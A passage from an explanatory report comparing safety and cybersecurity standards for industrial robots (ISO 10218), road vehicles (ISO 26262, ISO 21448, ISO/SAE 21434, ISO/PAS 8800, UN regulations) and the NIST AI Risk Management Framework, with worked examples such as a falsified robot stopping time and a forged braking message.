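A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, which according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) includes most industrial robots. Safety functions generally need PL d or SIL 2 on Class II robots and PL b or SIL 1 on Class I robots. Class II robots can hit a person much harder. A 10 kg mass moving at 250 millimetres per second carries about 0.3 joules of energy, whereas a 100 kg mass at 1.5 metres per second carries about 110. The class describes only the robot,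 so if an integrator fits a blade to a Class I arm, Part 2 covers the danger from the blade.

PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to a rate of between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. PL b and SIL 1 allow up to one per 100,000 hours.

The 2011 edition also required redundancy for PL d and SIL 2, so that a single fault would not disable the safety function. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that after years of debate the committee replaced this requirement with a limit of 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. At that limit, a thousand robots each running 5,000 hours a year would together have about two such failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if someone needs the protection while it is out of action.

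The committee member argues that modern electronics can be reliable enough without duplication, and that design errors matter more than random breakdowns in complex equipment. The second point is especially relevant to AI, because two cameras that run the same vision model may both miss the crouching worker. Similarly, two identical controllers will make the same mistake if both use the same wrong setting. Duplication still protects well against a part wearing out, so the change is easier to defend for electronics with a long record than for new sensors.

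### Calculating a safe distance

Part 1 provides for three methods of protecting people who share a space with a robot. In *hand-guided control*, a person steers the arm directly. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it gentle, and an annex to Part 2 gives limits for 29 regions of the body. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before they can reach it. This last method suits a fast arm like the one in the welding cell.

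The robot has to stop while the person is still far enough away. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for this protective separation distance in 2016, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas are now in a binding annex of Part 2. In the 2016 form, the distance S is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term, S_h, is how far the person walks toward the robot before it stops. Unless the system measures people's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. If the welding cell takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person could walk 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds.

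The arm may also be moving toward the person. S_r is the distance it travels before the brakes act, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. At 1.5 metres per second, it moves 0.15 metres during the reaction time. If it then slows evenly over half a second, its average speed is half the original and it moves another 0.375 metres.

C allows for the parts of the body that the sensor doesn't detect. A sensor that detects legs near the floor may miss an outstretched arm, so a typical allowance is 0.85 metres. The last two terms cover errors in measuring the positions of the person (Z_d, here 0.1 metres) and the robot (Z_r, here 0.015 metres). The total is 2.45 metres, and the controller has to begin stopping the robot as soon as anyone comes closer.

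### The same calculation after an attack

The stopping time is a stored number, like the speed limit that the intruder changed earlier. For robots that cannot limit their own stopping time or distance, Part 1 requires the maker to measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach. Suppose the maker correctly measures 0.5 seconds, and an intruder changes the stored value to 0.1 seconds. The brakes work as well as before, but the controller now calculates a much shorter distance.

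| Term | Correct stopping time, 0.5 s | Falsified stopping time, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.96 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.32 m |
| S_r, robot before braking | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| S_s, robot while braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 m | ½ × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.075 m |
| C, undetected reach | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Z_d, error in person's position | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
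| Z_r, error in robot's position | 0.015 m | 0.015 m |
| **Total** | **2.45 m** | **1.51 m** |

The robot now begins to stop when a person is 0.94 metres too close. If someone walks toward it with a hand stretched 0.85 metres ahead, the hand is 0.66 metres from the robot when the stop begins. The hand and the robot make contact about 0.22 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at about 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the Class I speed limit. With the correct stopping time, the robot would have stopped about 0.1 metres from the hand, which is the allowance for measurement errors.

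No part of the cell has failed in the way that a performance level measures. The sensor detected the person, the controller calculated correctly, and the brakes worked as well as in the manufacturer's tests. A PL e system using the same false number would give the same result. If the integrator had copied the altered settings to 50 cells, all 50 would stop too late.

The standard includes some protection against this. Hartmann and colleagues report that makers and integrators must now protect safety settings with a checksum, a short number that the system computes from all the settings. If a memory fault alters the stopping time, the checksum no longer matches and the system can block operation. But if an intruder changes the settings with the normal configuration software, the software may automatically generate a new, valid checksum. Factory staff would notice the change only if they compared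 the new checksum with the one recorded when the cell was first approved. That comparison takes little effort and is worth making routine.

A physical limit on the robot, such as a light arm, is harder to attack than a stored speed or force limit, which an intruder can change.

### What the cybersecurity clauses require

Clause 5.1.16 of Part 1 requires the maker to assess the cyber threats to the robot. If the assessment finds a relevant risk, the maker must take measures such as checking users' identities, securing the communication interfaces and encrypting connections. Clause 7.5.11 requires the user handbook to describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and to state that organisational measures are also necessary. Clause 5.2.16 of Part 2 requires the integrator to assess threats to the finished cell and protect its controls against unauthorised access.

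The maker's duty to take measures is therefore conditional, and its scope depends on whether the condition is a security risk or a safety risk. Hartmann and colleagues describe the condition as a threat that may lead to a "security risk(s)", so the possible theft of a welding program would be enough to require protection. If the condition is a "safety risk", the maker would have to protect against the theft only if it could contribute to an injury.

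The narrower meaning fits the rest of the document better, since the foreword says the new requirements cover cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The wider meaning would also make the condition almost pointless, because nearly every cyber threat creates some security risk. Still, a maker should settle which meaning applies from the clause itself before deciding that a threat needs no response.

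IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of control and protective systems, includes a similar condition. Under its 2010 edition, which ISO 10218 cites, engineers consider malicious and unauthorised acts during the hazard analysis. If such an act is reasonably foreseeable, they should then carry out a separate analysis of security threats. In late 2024, Analog Devices reported that the committee had submitted drafts of all parts of a new version for a vote.

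Under IEC 61508, a full security analysis follows only if safety engineers decide that an attack is foreseeable. This is a weakness, because they may not know how an attacker would get in. ISO 10218 requires a threat assessment in every case, and only the countermeasures depend on its result. This is better, provided that whoever does the assessment understands computer networks as well as robots.

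According to ELE Times, it has always been controversial whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity at all. It is reasonable to argue for keeping the cybersecurity clauses short, because methods of attack change faster than a standard that took years to revise, and a robot with no network connection may not need encrypted communications. The committee member still would have preferred more emphasis on IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial security, but was glad to have the clauses because the new EU Machinery Regulation gives security more weight.

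ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026) lists a forthcoming guide to using Part 2 that reached the committee draft stage in March 2026. According to ELE Times, the guide will expand on the limited cybersecurity information in ISO 10218.

### Where the security work is done

ISO 10218 refers readers to IEC TS 63074 (IEC, 2023), a technical specification on how security problems can affect the safety controls of machinery. The specification covers countermeasures against corruption of those controls, with separate sections on portable devices, wireless links, remote access and direct physical connections. It also has an annex on events that should prompt a new security assessment. This matters for robots because an assessment may become out of date when someone connects the cell to another network, even if the arm and its program stay the same.

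IEC TS 63074 refers in turn to IEC 62443 for most of the technical detail. ISO lists neither document among the standards that form part of Part 1's requirements, so a maker can probably comply with Part 1 by using another sound method. Buyers who want makers to follow IEC 62443 should require it in the contract.

Work under IEC 62443 starts by dividing the equipment into zones and conduits. In a guide to managing security risks, VDMA, the German association of machine builders, separates the office network from the industrial network and places a buffer between them. The welding cell would sit in the industrial network, and its safety controller could have a zone of its own. Someone who broke into an office computer would have to cross several boundaries to reach the stopping time.

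The engineers next decide how strong an attacker each zone must withstand. IEC 62443 expresses this as a *security level* (SL):

| Security level | Attacker the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| SL 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
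| SL 4 | A highly motivated attacker with sophisticated methods and extensive resources |

The shift leader who borrows a colleague's password belongs near the bottom of this scale, and the group behind Triton near the top. Vitek Boden, who attacked the Maroochy sewage system, is harder to place because he had expert knowledge of the equipment and strong motivation but few resources. The planner has to decide which of these matters most.

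The level chosen for a zone is its target. Engineers then select measures under seven headings, which include identifying users, controlling what they may do, protecting the integrity of the system and restricting the flow of data. A zone can need a high level under one heading and a lower one under another. For example, the safety controller needs strong protection against changes to its settings, but perhaps much less against someone reading them.

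Railways already follow a similar sequence. EULYNX's *Security Guideline* (2023), for railway control systems, starts with zones and conduits, moves on to types of attacker and preliminary security levels, and ends with a catalogue of threats and then the final targets. Robot integrators could use the same order, although they would need their own list of threats.

Security levels (SL) and performance levels (PL) cannot be converted into each other. PL d describes how rarely a safety function fails dangerously by itself. SL 3 describes the kind of attacker a zone should resist, but doesn't estimate how often one will try. Meeting one level therefore doesn't show that a system meets the other. For example, a controller can meet PL d and still accept a default password.

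One practical way to combine the safety and security work is to start with the safety functions. A report by VTT, a Finnish research centre, includes an example risk assessment for a single safety function. For separation monitoring, the team would list the sensor readings, the stored stopping time and the stop signal, and ask who could change or block each one and how. This keeps the security review focused on things that could hurt someone.

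The 2025 edition also sets requirements for safety messages sent over networks inside the robot, including protection against corruption, delay and *masking*, in which a false message passes for a genuine one. According to ELE Times, it concentrates on the *black channel* approach, in which the devices at each end check the messages instead of relying on the network to deliver them correctly. These checks are good at catching accidental errors, but they stop an attacker only if the attacker cannot forge messages that pass them. Preventing such forgery usually requires secret keys or some other cryptographic protection.

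Dividing security among three parties leaves room for false assumptions. A robot maker might assume that every customer will put the robot behind a firewall. The integrator might then add a modem for remote maintenance, and the factory might never change the modem's password. This could happen even if each party sensibly assessed the part it knew about. The handbook is meant to prevent this by passing information from each party to the next, so it needs to state what the maker and integrator assumed about the network as well as which security features they installed.

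Hartmann and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity has become an inseparable component of functional safety. The falsified stopping time shows that the dangers are linked, but the work is easier to separate. A safety engineer can calculate the separation distance and the reliability of the brakes without choosing any security measures, and a network specialist can secure the cell without knowing either figure. The standard gives them a reason to talk to each other but leaves most of the method to them.

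### What the safety condition leaves out

If the condition in clause 5.1.16 means a safety risk, it excludes many attacks that would matter a great deal to a factory. An intruder could copy the welding programs and sell them to a competitor, or watch workers through the cell's camera. Criminals could lock the controllers and demand a ransom while the robots stand still. None of these attacks has to make the arm move dangerously, so another standard, a contract or a law would have to cover them.

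Some attacks are harder to classify. Suppose an intruder instead raises the stopping time from 0.5 to 2 seconds. The calculated separation distance rises to about 6 metres, and the robot stops whenever anyone walks through that part of the factory. The immediate effect is lost production, but after a week of constant stops, a frustrated supervisor might switch the monitoring off and put people in danger.

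An intruder could also weaken every weld slightly without changing how the arm moves. This would not put the operator at greater risk, but it might endanger the people who later drive the cars. ISO 10218 is mainly about protecting those who work with the robot, so an assessment that looks only for dangerous movements would miss this attack.

Attackers may also steal information to prepare for causing physical harm. A stolen configuration file could reveal how the safety functions work and which settings an attacker would need to change. Assessors should therefore follow an attack through several steps before they conclude that safety is not at risk.

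### Robots and places outside the standard

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that normally keep the public out. These include warehouses and laboratories as well as factories. The standard excludes:

- service robots in places open to the public, and consumer robots in homes;
- medical and healthcare robots, and prosthetics;
- military and law-enforcement robots;
- underwater, airborne and space robots;
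- machines that lift or carry people.

Part 2 also excludes cranes and forklift trucks. The standard therefore doesn't cover several machines in the accident and attack records, including robotaxis, the laser-guided forklift that crushed a worker and the robot vacuum cleaners that Sammy Azdoufal could access. It also doesn't cover humanoid robots when they work among the public.

ISO 10218 only partly covers mobile robots. Its definition of an industrial robot includes an arm on a mobile platform, but both parts of the standard exclude hazards from the platform's movement. The standard is relevant to the risk of the arm hitting someone, but the integrator needs another standard for the risk of the platform running over someone's foot, even though an attacker who takes over the whole machine can cause either injury.

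The standard also excludes several working conditions, such as explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and underground use, because they bring hazards that an ordinary factory does not have. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication in February 2025. Factories often keep robots for many years, so a large share of those now in use were built when ISO 10218 did not require makers to consider an intruder.

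## How do the car standards separate faults, design limits and attacks?

The car industry uses a separate standard for each main type of cause of harm, whereas ISO 10218 covers them all in one document. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

Automatic emergency braking is a good example of how the division works. A camera, often with a radar, watches the road ahead. A computer decides whether a collision is about to happen, and a brake controller applies the brakes if the driver has not. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car does not brake. Any of these could be the reason:

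- A short circuit had cut the power to the camera.
- The sun was low behind the pedestrian, and the computer could not pick out a person in the glare.
- An attacker had sent a forged message over the car's internal network, reporting that the driver was pressing the accelerator to the floor. Many emergency braking systems give way when a driver does that.

### Which standard covers which cause

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) assigns the possible causes of a dangerous event to different standards. In shortened form, the assignments are:

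| Cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Fault in an electrical or electronic system | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including one in an AI algorithm | ISO 21448 |
| Controls or displays that confuse, overload or distract the user | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack that exploits a vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |
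| Messages from roadside equipment, other vehicles or external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 |
| Surroundings, such as weather, other road users or electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several others |
| The sensor technology itself, such as a laser beam that damages eyes | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |

The short circuit, the low sun and the forged message each have one clear place in this table, but some other events can have two, depending on their cause. For example, when a roadside transmitter sends a car false information, ISO 21448 applies if the transmitter is badly designed, and ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone has broken into it.

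ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) also lists what ISO 21448 excludes:

- faults that ISO 26262 covers;
- cybersecurity threats;
- hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor;
- electric shock, fire, smoke, radiation and similar hazards, unless the intended function directly causes them;
- deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which the standard calls feature abuse.

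The standard is also not meant for older functions with well-established tests, such as airbags. Deliberate abuse and altered road signs are harder to classify than the three braking failures.

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, while ISO 21448 assumes that engineers have dealt with faults under ISO 26262. A company that applies only one of these standards therefore leaves out part of the safety argument.

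The boundary between a fault and a functional insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO 26262 covers systematic faults, such as programming errors, as well as parts that wear out. ISO acknowledges that one could call a functional insufficiency a systematic fault, but keeps the two separate because they need different remedies. For example, if the specification required the braking system to detect pedestrians with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, and a programmer's mistake prevented it, the cause would be a fault. If the specification did not cover low sun, or the camera was not capable of detecting pedestrians in it, the cause would be a functional insufficiency.

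### The short circuit under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They define the system, list the ways it could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with driving situations. They then rate each pair for *severity* (how badly it could injure someone), *exposure* (how often the car is in that situation) and *controllability* (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm).

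| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | More than 10% of driving time | – |

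The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). ISO 26262 sets out the levels in a lookup table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

For the short circuit, severity is class 3 because a car can kill a pedestrian. Suppose the team puts exposure to pedestrians crossing close ahead in class 3. The driver still has a working brake pedal, so the team might put controllability in class 2. The classes add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. A team could argue that the level should be lower because a car whose emergency braking has failed is no worse than an older car that never had it. That argument is reasonable if the driver knows about the failure, but weaker if the driver has come to rely on the system.

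If the same braking system is in a robotaxi, no driver can press the pedal, so controllability is class 3. The car spends much of its day among pedestrians, so exposure rises to class 4. The total is now 10, so the same short circuit requires ASIL D.

The level determines how much work follows. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at ASIL D and one per 10 million hours at ASIL C, and recommends the ASIL C target at ASIL B. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows about four such failures a year and the ASIL B figure about 40. Higher levels also call for stricter reviews and tests, because no one can calculate a failure rate for a programmer's mistake.

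In an ordinary car, a circuit might detect the loss of power and turn on a warning light for the driver. A robotaxi needs more, such as a second camera on its own power supply and enough remaining function to reach a safe stop. None of these measures would help in low sun, because the camera still has power, the circuit detects no fault, and a second camera beside the first faces the same glare.

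### Low sun under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 treats the accident as a chain of events. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that activates a functional insufficiency, here the low sun behind the pedestrian. The insufficiency might be a camera that handles bright and dark areas poorly in the same image, or a vision model trained on too few pictures with glare. The computer then reports a clear road, and the car does not brake. ISO notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can also matter for camera sensors.

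Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the driver, but the sun that blinds the camera is probably in the driver's eyes too. Engineers who assume an average driver on an average day would therefore overestimate controllability in the conditions where the system is weakest.

Misuse can be direct or indirect. *Direct misuse* helps trigger the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. *Indirect misuse* makes the result worse or harder to avoid, as when a driver falls asleep while supervising the car. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this model well. The triggering condition was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the insufficiency was the software's failure to predict her path, and the indirect misuse was the operator looking at her phone.

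The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system copes, and the engineers know it | Area 2: the engineers know the system may fail |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the system may fail, and nobody knows |

Engineers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. If they already know that low sun is a problem, it belongs in area 2, and they can stage it on a test track, change the design and test again. ISO 21448 groups the possible changes into improvements to the system, restrictions on its function, handing authority back to the driver, and measures against misuse. For low sun, the maker could add a radar, train the model on more pictures with glare, or limit the car's speed when the system detects that glare is impairing the camera.

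Area 3 is harder because engineers cannot stage a scenario that nobody has thought of. They look for such scenarios through long road trials, varied simulations and analysis of accidents. After release, they monitor cars in use. ISO added a separate clause on this monitoring in the 2022 edition. A scenario may stay hazardous for some time after it moves from area 3 to area 2, as Waymo's repeated recalls over closed roads suggest.

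A more sensitive system would miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. ISO's example of a triggering condition is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The maker therefore needs limits on both false braking and missed pedestrians.

An *acceptance criterion* is the level of risk the maker has to stay within. It may come from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. A *validation target* is the test result that supports the claim that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run without any dangerous behaviour.

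The legal test for emergency braking is narrower. *UN Regulation No. 152*, on approving these systems in cars and vans, prohibits testing while driving toward or away from a low sun. This makes the results easier to repeat, but a car can pass without anyone having tested it in the conditions in this example. The test also has a gap at night. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, reports that a UN working group agreed in November 2026 to prioritize night tests with pedestrians. The new requirements should enter into force in September 2028, followed by a transition of two to three years.

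### How many kilometres support a claimed rate

If the acceptance criterion allows the car to fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million km, how far must it drive without such a failure to support the claim that it meets the criterion?

If failures happen independently at a steady rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of none in *d* kilometres is e^(−rd). For 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a car no better than the limit would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rd) to 0.05 gives:

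d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The car must therefore drive about three times the claimed average distance between failures without a failure. The last column of the table is based on a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 40 km/h, which together cover 35 million km a year.

| Claimed rate | Event-free distance needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 3 days |
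| 1 in 10 million km | 30 million km | 10 months |
| 1 in 100 million km | 300 million km | 8½ years |

If one failure occurs, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the test distance for the middle row increases from 30 million to about 47 million km. With two failures, the multiplier is about 6.3.

The rate in the bottom row is close to the rate of road deaths in many rich countries. A maker would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show from distance alone that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million km) are on that scale, but very few companies have driven that far.

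The formula also applies only if the test resembles later use. A fleet that drives only at midday could cover 30 million km without ever driving in low sun. Similarly, kilometres driven before a software update are weaker evidence about the updated version.

Testing the known scenario directly can be much faster. Suppose traffic data suggest that a car meets a pedestrian against a low sun once every 10,000 km. To fail no more than once in 10 million km, the system can miss at most one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. By the same formula, about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would support that rate. A car would have to drive about 30 million km on ordinary roads to meet that many. But the result covers only this scenario, and it depends on the 10,000 km estimate and on how closely the staged encounters resemble real ones. The method therefore suits area 2, while area 3 still requires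 long road trials.

The calculation is of little use against the forged message, because an attacker can choose when to act.

### The forged message under ISO/SAE 21434

Many cars connect their controllers with a network called CAN. Each CAN message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it, so any device on the network can send a message labelled as accelerator position. An attacker might reach the network through a connected entertainment system, as in the Jeep demonstration, or by plugging a device into the car. A forged accelerator message would make the braking system give way as if the driver had pressed the pedal, even if the camera and vision model were working perfectly.

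ISO/SAE International's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) sets out a framework for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's design to its decommissioning, without prescribing particular technical solutions. Its main method is a threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what needs protection, such as the integrity of the accelerator message, then describe the threats and the routes an attacker could take.

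Next they rate the *impact* on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy separately, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The theft of a driver's location data is therefore also covered. ISO 10218 is less clear, because its cybersecurity clause may cover only attacks that could injure someone. The ratings for safety follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, which helps safety and security engineers compare their assessments. A possible death, for example, is class 3 for the safety engineer and severe for the security engineer.

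The standard uses *attack feasibility* in place of probability. One method in its annexes assigns points for the effort an attack requires, so a higher total means a harder attack. The first column below is for a case where only specialists know how to forge the message, and the second is for a case where someone has begun to sell a device that does it.

| Effort required | Specialists only | Device on sale |
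|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the car | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** |
| **Feasibility** | **Low** | **High** |

The engineers combine impact and feasibility into a *risk value* from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). In the standard's example matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 3 if its feasibility is low and 5 if it is high. The risk has therefore risen even though the car is unchanged, while the ASIL for the short circuit would have stayed the same. This is why a security assessment needs updating whenever knowledge about attacks changes, even if the design does not.

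Companies can choose other scoring methods, and two teams could reasonably disagree about whether an attack needs a week or a month, which changes the score in the table by three points. The resulting risk values are best used to rank threats, since a 4 does not necessarily mean twice the danger of a 2.

The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it. To reduce it, engineers could add a cryptographic code that only a controller with a secret key can produce, and a counter that prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. They could also put a gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes. A safety measure may also help, because a brake controller that compares the message with a separate signal from the pedal can reject a false report whether a fault or an attacker produced it.

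ISO/SAE 21434 also includes *cybersecurity assurance levels*, which, like ASILs, set how rigorous the engineering work should be. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) reported that a more detailed specification of these levels was due in early 2026.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

In 2022, ISO's table placed the insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448, which gives limited guidance on building a learned model. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. It adapts the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and covers both faults and insufficient performance.

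The adaptation is necessary because the usual software checks work poorly on learned models. Engineers often measure whether their tests have run every branch of a program, but in a typical vision model, almost any picture runs nearly all of the code. A photograph of an empty car park could give nearly full coverage without testing whether the model detects pedestrians.

ISO/PAS 8800 therefore treats data as something to engineer. Developers write requirements for the training and test data, check that the data meet them, and keep the data up to date. For the braking system, one requirement might be that the data include pictures of pedestrians in light and dark clothes, with the sun at several heights and angles. Another might be that no picture appears in both the training set and the test set.

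The developers also need to measure performance separately in difficult conditions. Suppose 1% of the test pictures were taken when the sun was low, and the model finds the pedestrian in 90% of those and 99.9% of the rest. Its overall score is 99.8%, even though it misses one pedestrian in ten in low sun.

The specification also covers the choice of model and the system around it, safety analysis, testing, monitoring after release and the final safety argument. It does not set one accuracy figure for every model. That is reasonable, since the accuracy needed depends on what else protects the pedestrian, but it means the maker and the assessor must agree on how accurate each model needs to be.

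### How UN regulations make parts of this binding

United Nations regulations under a 1958 agreement on vehicles make some of the duties in these voluntary standards legally binding. In countries that apply a regulation, a maker needs approval from an authority before selling a type of vehicle, and the other countries recognise that approval. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) names the European Union, Japan and South Korea among the places that use this system.

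UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to show that they have protected each vehicle type. An annex to *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists forged messages as a threat, and the matching protection is for the vehicle to check that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered. VicOne, a car-security company, reports in *UN R155 compliance* that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

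Manufacturers may meet Regulation 155 without using ISO/SAE 21434, but most have little reason to avoid it. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the two as closely matched. The related Regulation 156 covers software updates.

UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a motorway lane and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. It draws on the ideas behind ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by having the approval authority examine how the maker has dealt with both failures and hazards that arise without any failure. It relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity.

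According to a copy in the legal database Lexploria, Regulation 157 sets a following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, or 1.6 seconds of travel. The car must also avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in, if that vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and certain other conditions hold. In situations these rules don't cover, the car must limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

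The newest rules, in draft UN Regulation 185, extend that general benchmark to many kinds of automated driving systems, including robotaxis. According to Inside Global Tech, the maker must submit a safety case to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The rules also cover foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity and software updates. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that makers must have their safety management audited, monitor performance on the road and equip each vehicle to record safety data. These records could help investigators tell a short circuit from a forged message, as long as an attacker cannot alter them.

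*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the negotiations, describes these rules as relying less on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This is probably the right choice for automated driving in cities, where no list of tests could include every hazardous scenario. A maker also cannot tune its car to pass a short list of known tests. But authorities need engineers who can find what a maker left out of its safety case, whereas they can check a fixed requirement such as following distance with simple equipment.

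Deciding what the car must respond to is also difficult. UNECE reports that one expert proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the situations to consider. The experts agreed to keep discussing the definition.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) combines faults and design limits in one assessment, which covers performance in ordinary, critical and failure situations. The low sun would probably count as a critical situation and the short circuit as a failure.

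Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice, dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

The same forum approved a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The regulation doesn't bind car makers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it cannot.

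### Current editions and revisions

| Document | Current edition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Revision planned |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, August 2021 | Second edition, 2029 or later |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Conversion to another type of document or withdrawal within six years |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, June 2026 | In force from about 30 January 2027, unless governments object |

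ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) shows that a 12-week vote on the draft of Part 10 of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the testing and certification company UL, predicted publication in 2027 and listed AI among the topics to be updated. The new draft of Part 10 still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so problems caused by low sun would still fall under ISO 21448.

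The security standard will keep its current role for longer. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The committee has decided to keep the standard's scope. The UN rules may change sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to Regulation 185, with final drafts due by January 2029. A separate UN group is due to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

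## How does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework divide them?

NIST, the US standards institute, treats safety and security as two qualities an AI system should have, so an attack that injures someone counts against both. The car standards instead sort accidents by cause, and most causes fall mainly under one standard.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use. A bank that screens loan applications and a utility that treats drinking water can therefore use the same framework.

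### An AI system that controls a chlorine pump

Suppose a water utility uses an AI system to control the pump that adds chlorine to drinking water. The system sets the pump's speed based on the flow, cloudiness and temperature of the incoming water and the chlorine left after treatment. Too little chlorine lets germs reach people's taps, and a large overdose can also make people ill. The plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so the pump normally adds 1 kilogram an hour.

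NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) organises the utility's work into four functions:

- *Govern*: the utility sets its policies, trains its staff and decides who is responsible for the pump.
- *Map*: it describes the plant, the people who drink the water, the limits of the model's knowledge and the possible harms. It also records how much risk it will accept.
- *Measure*: it tests the system before use and monitors it afterwards.
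- *Manage*: it ranks the risks and responds to them, which includes deciding whether to use the system at all.

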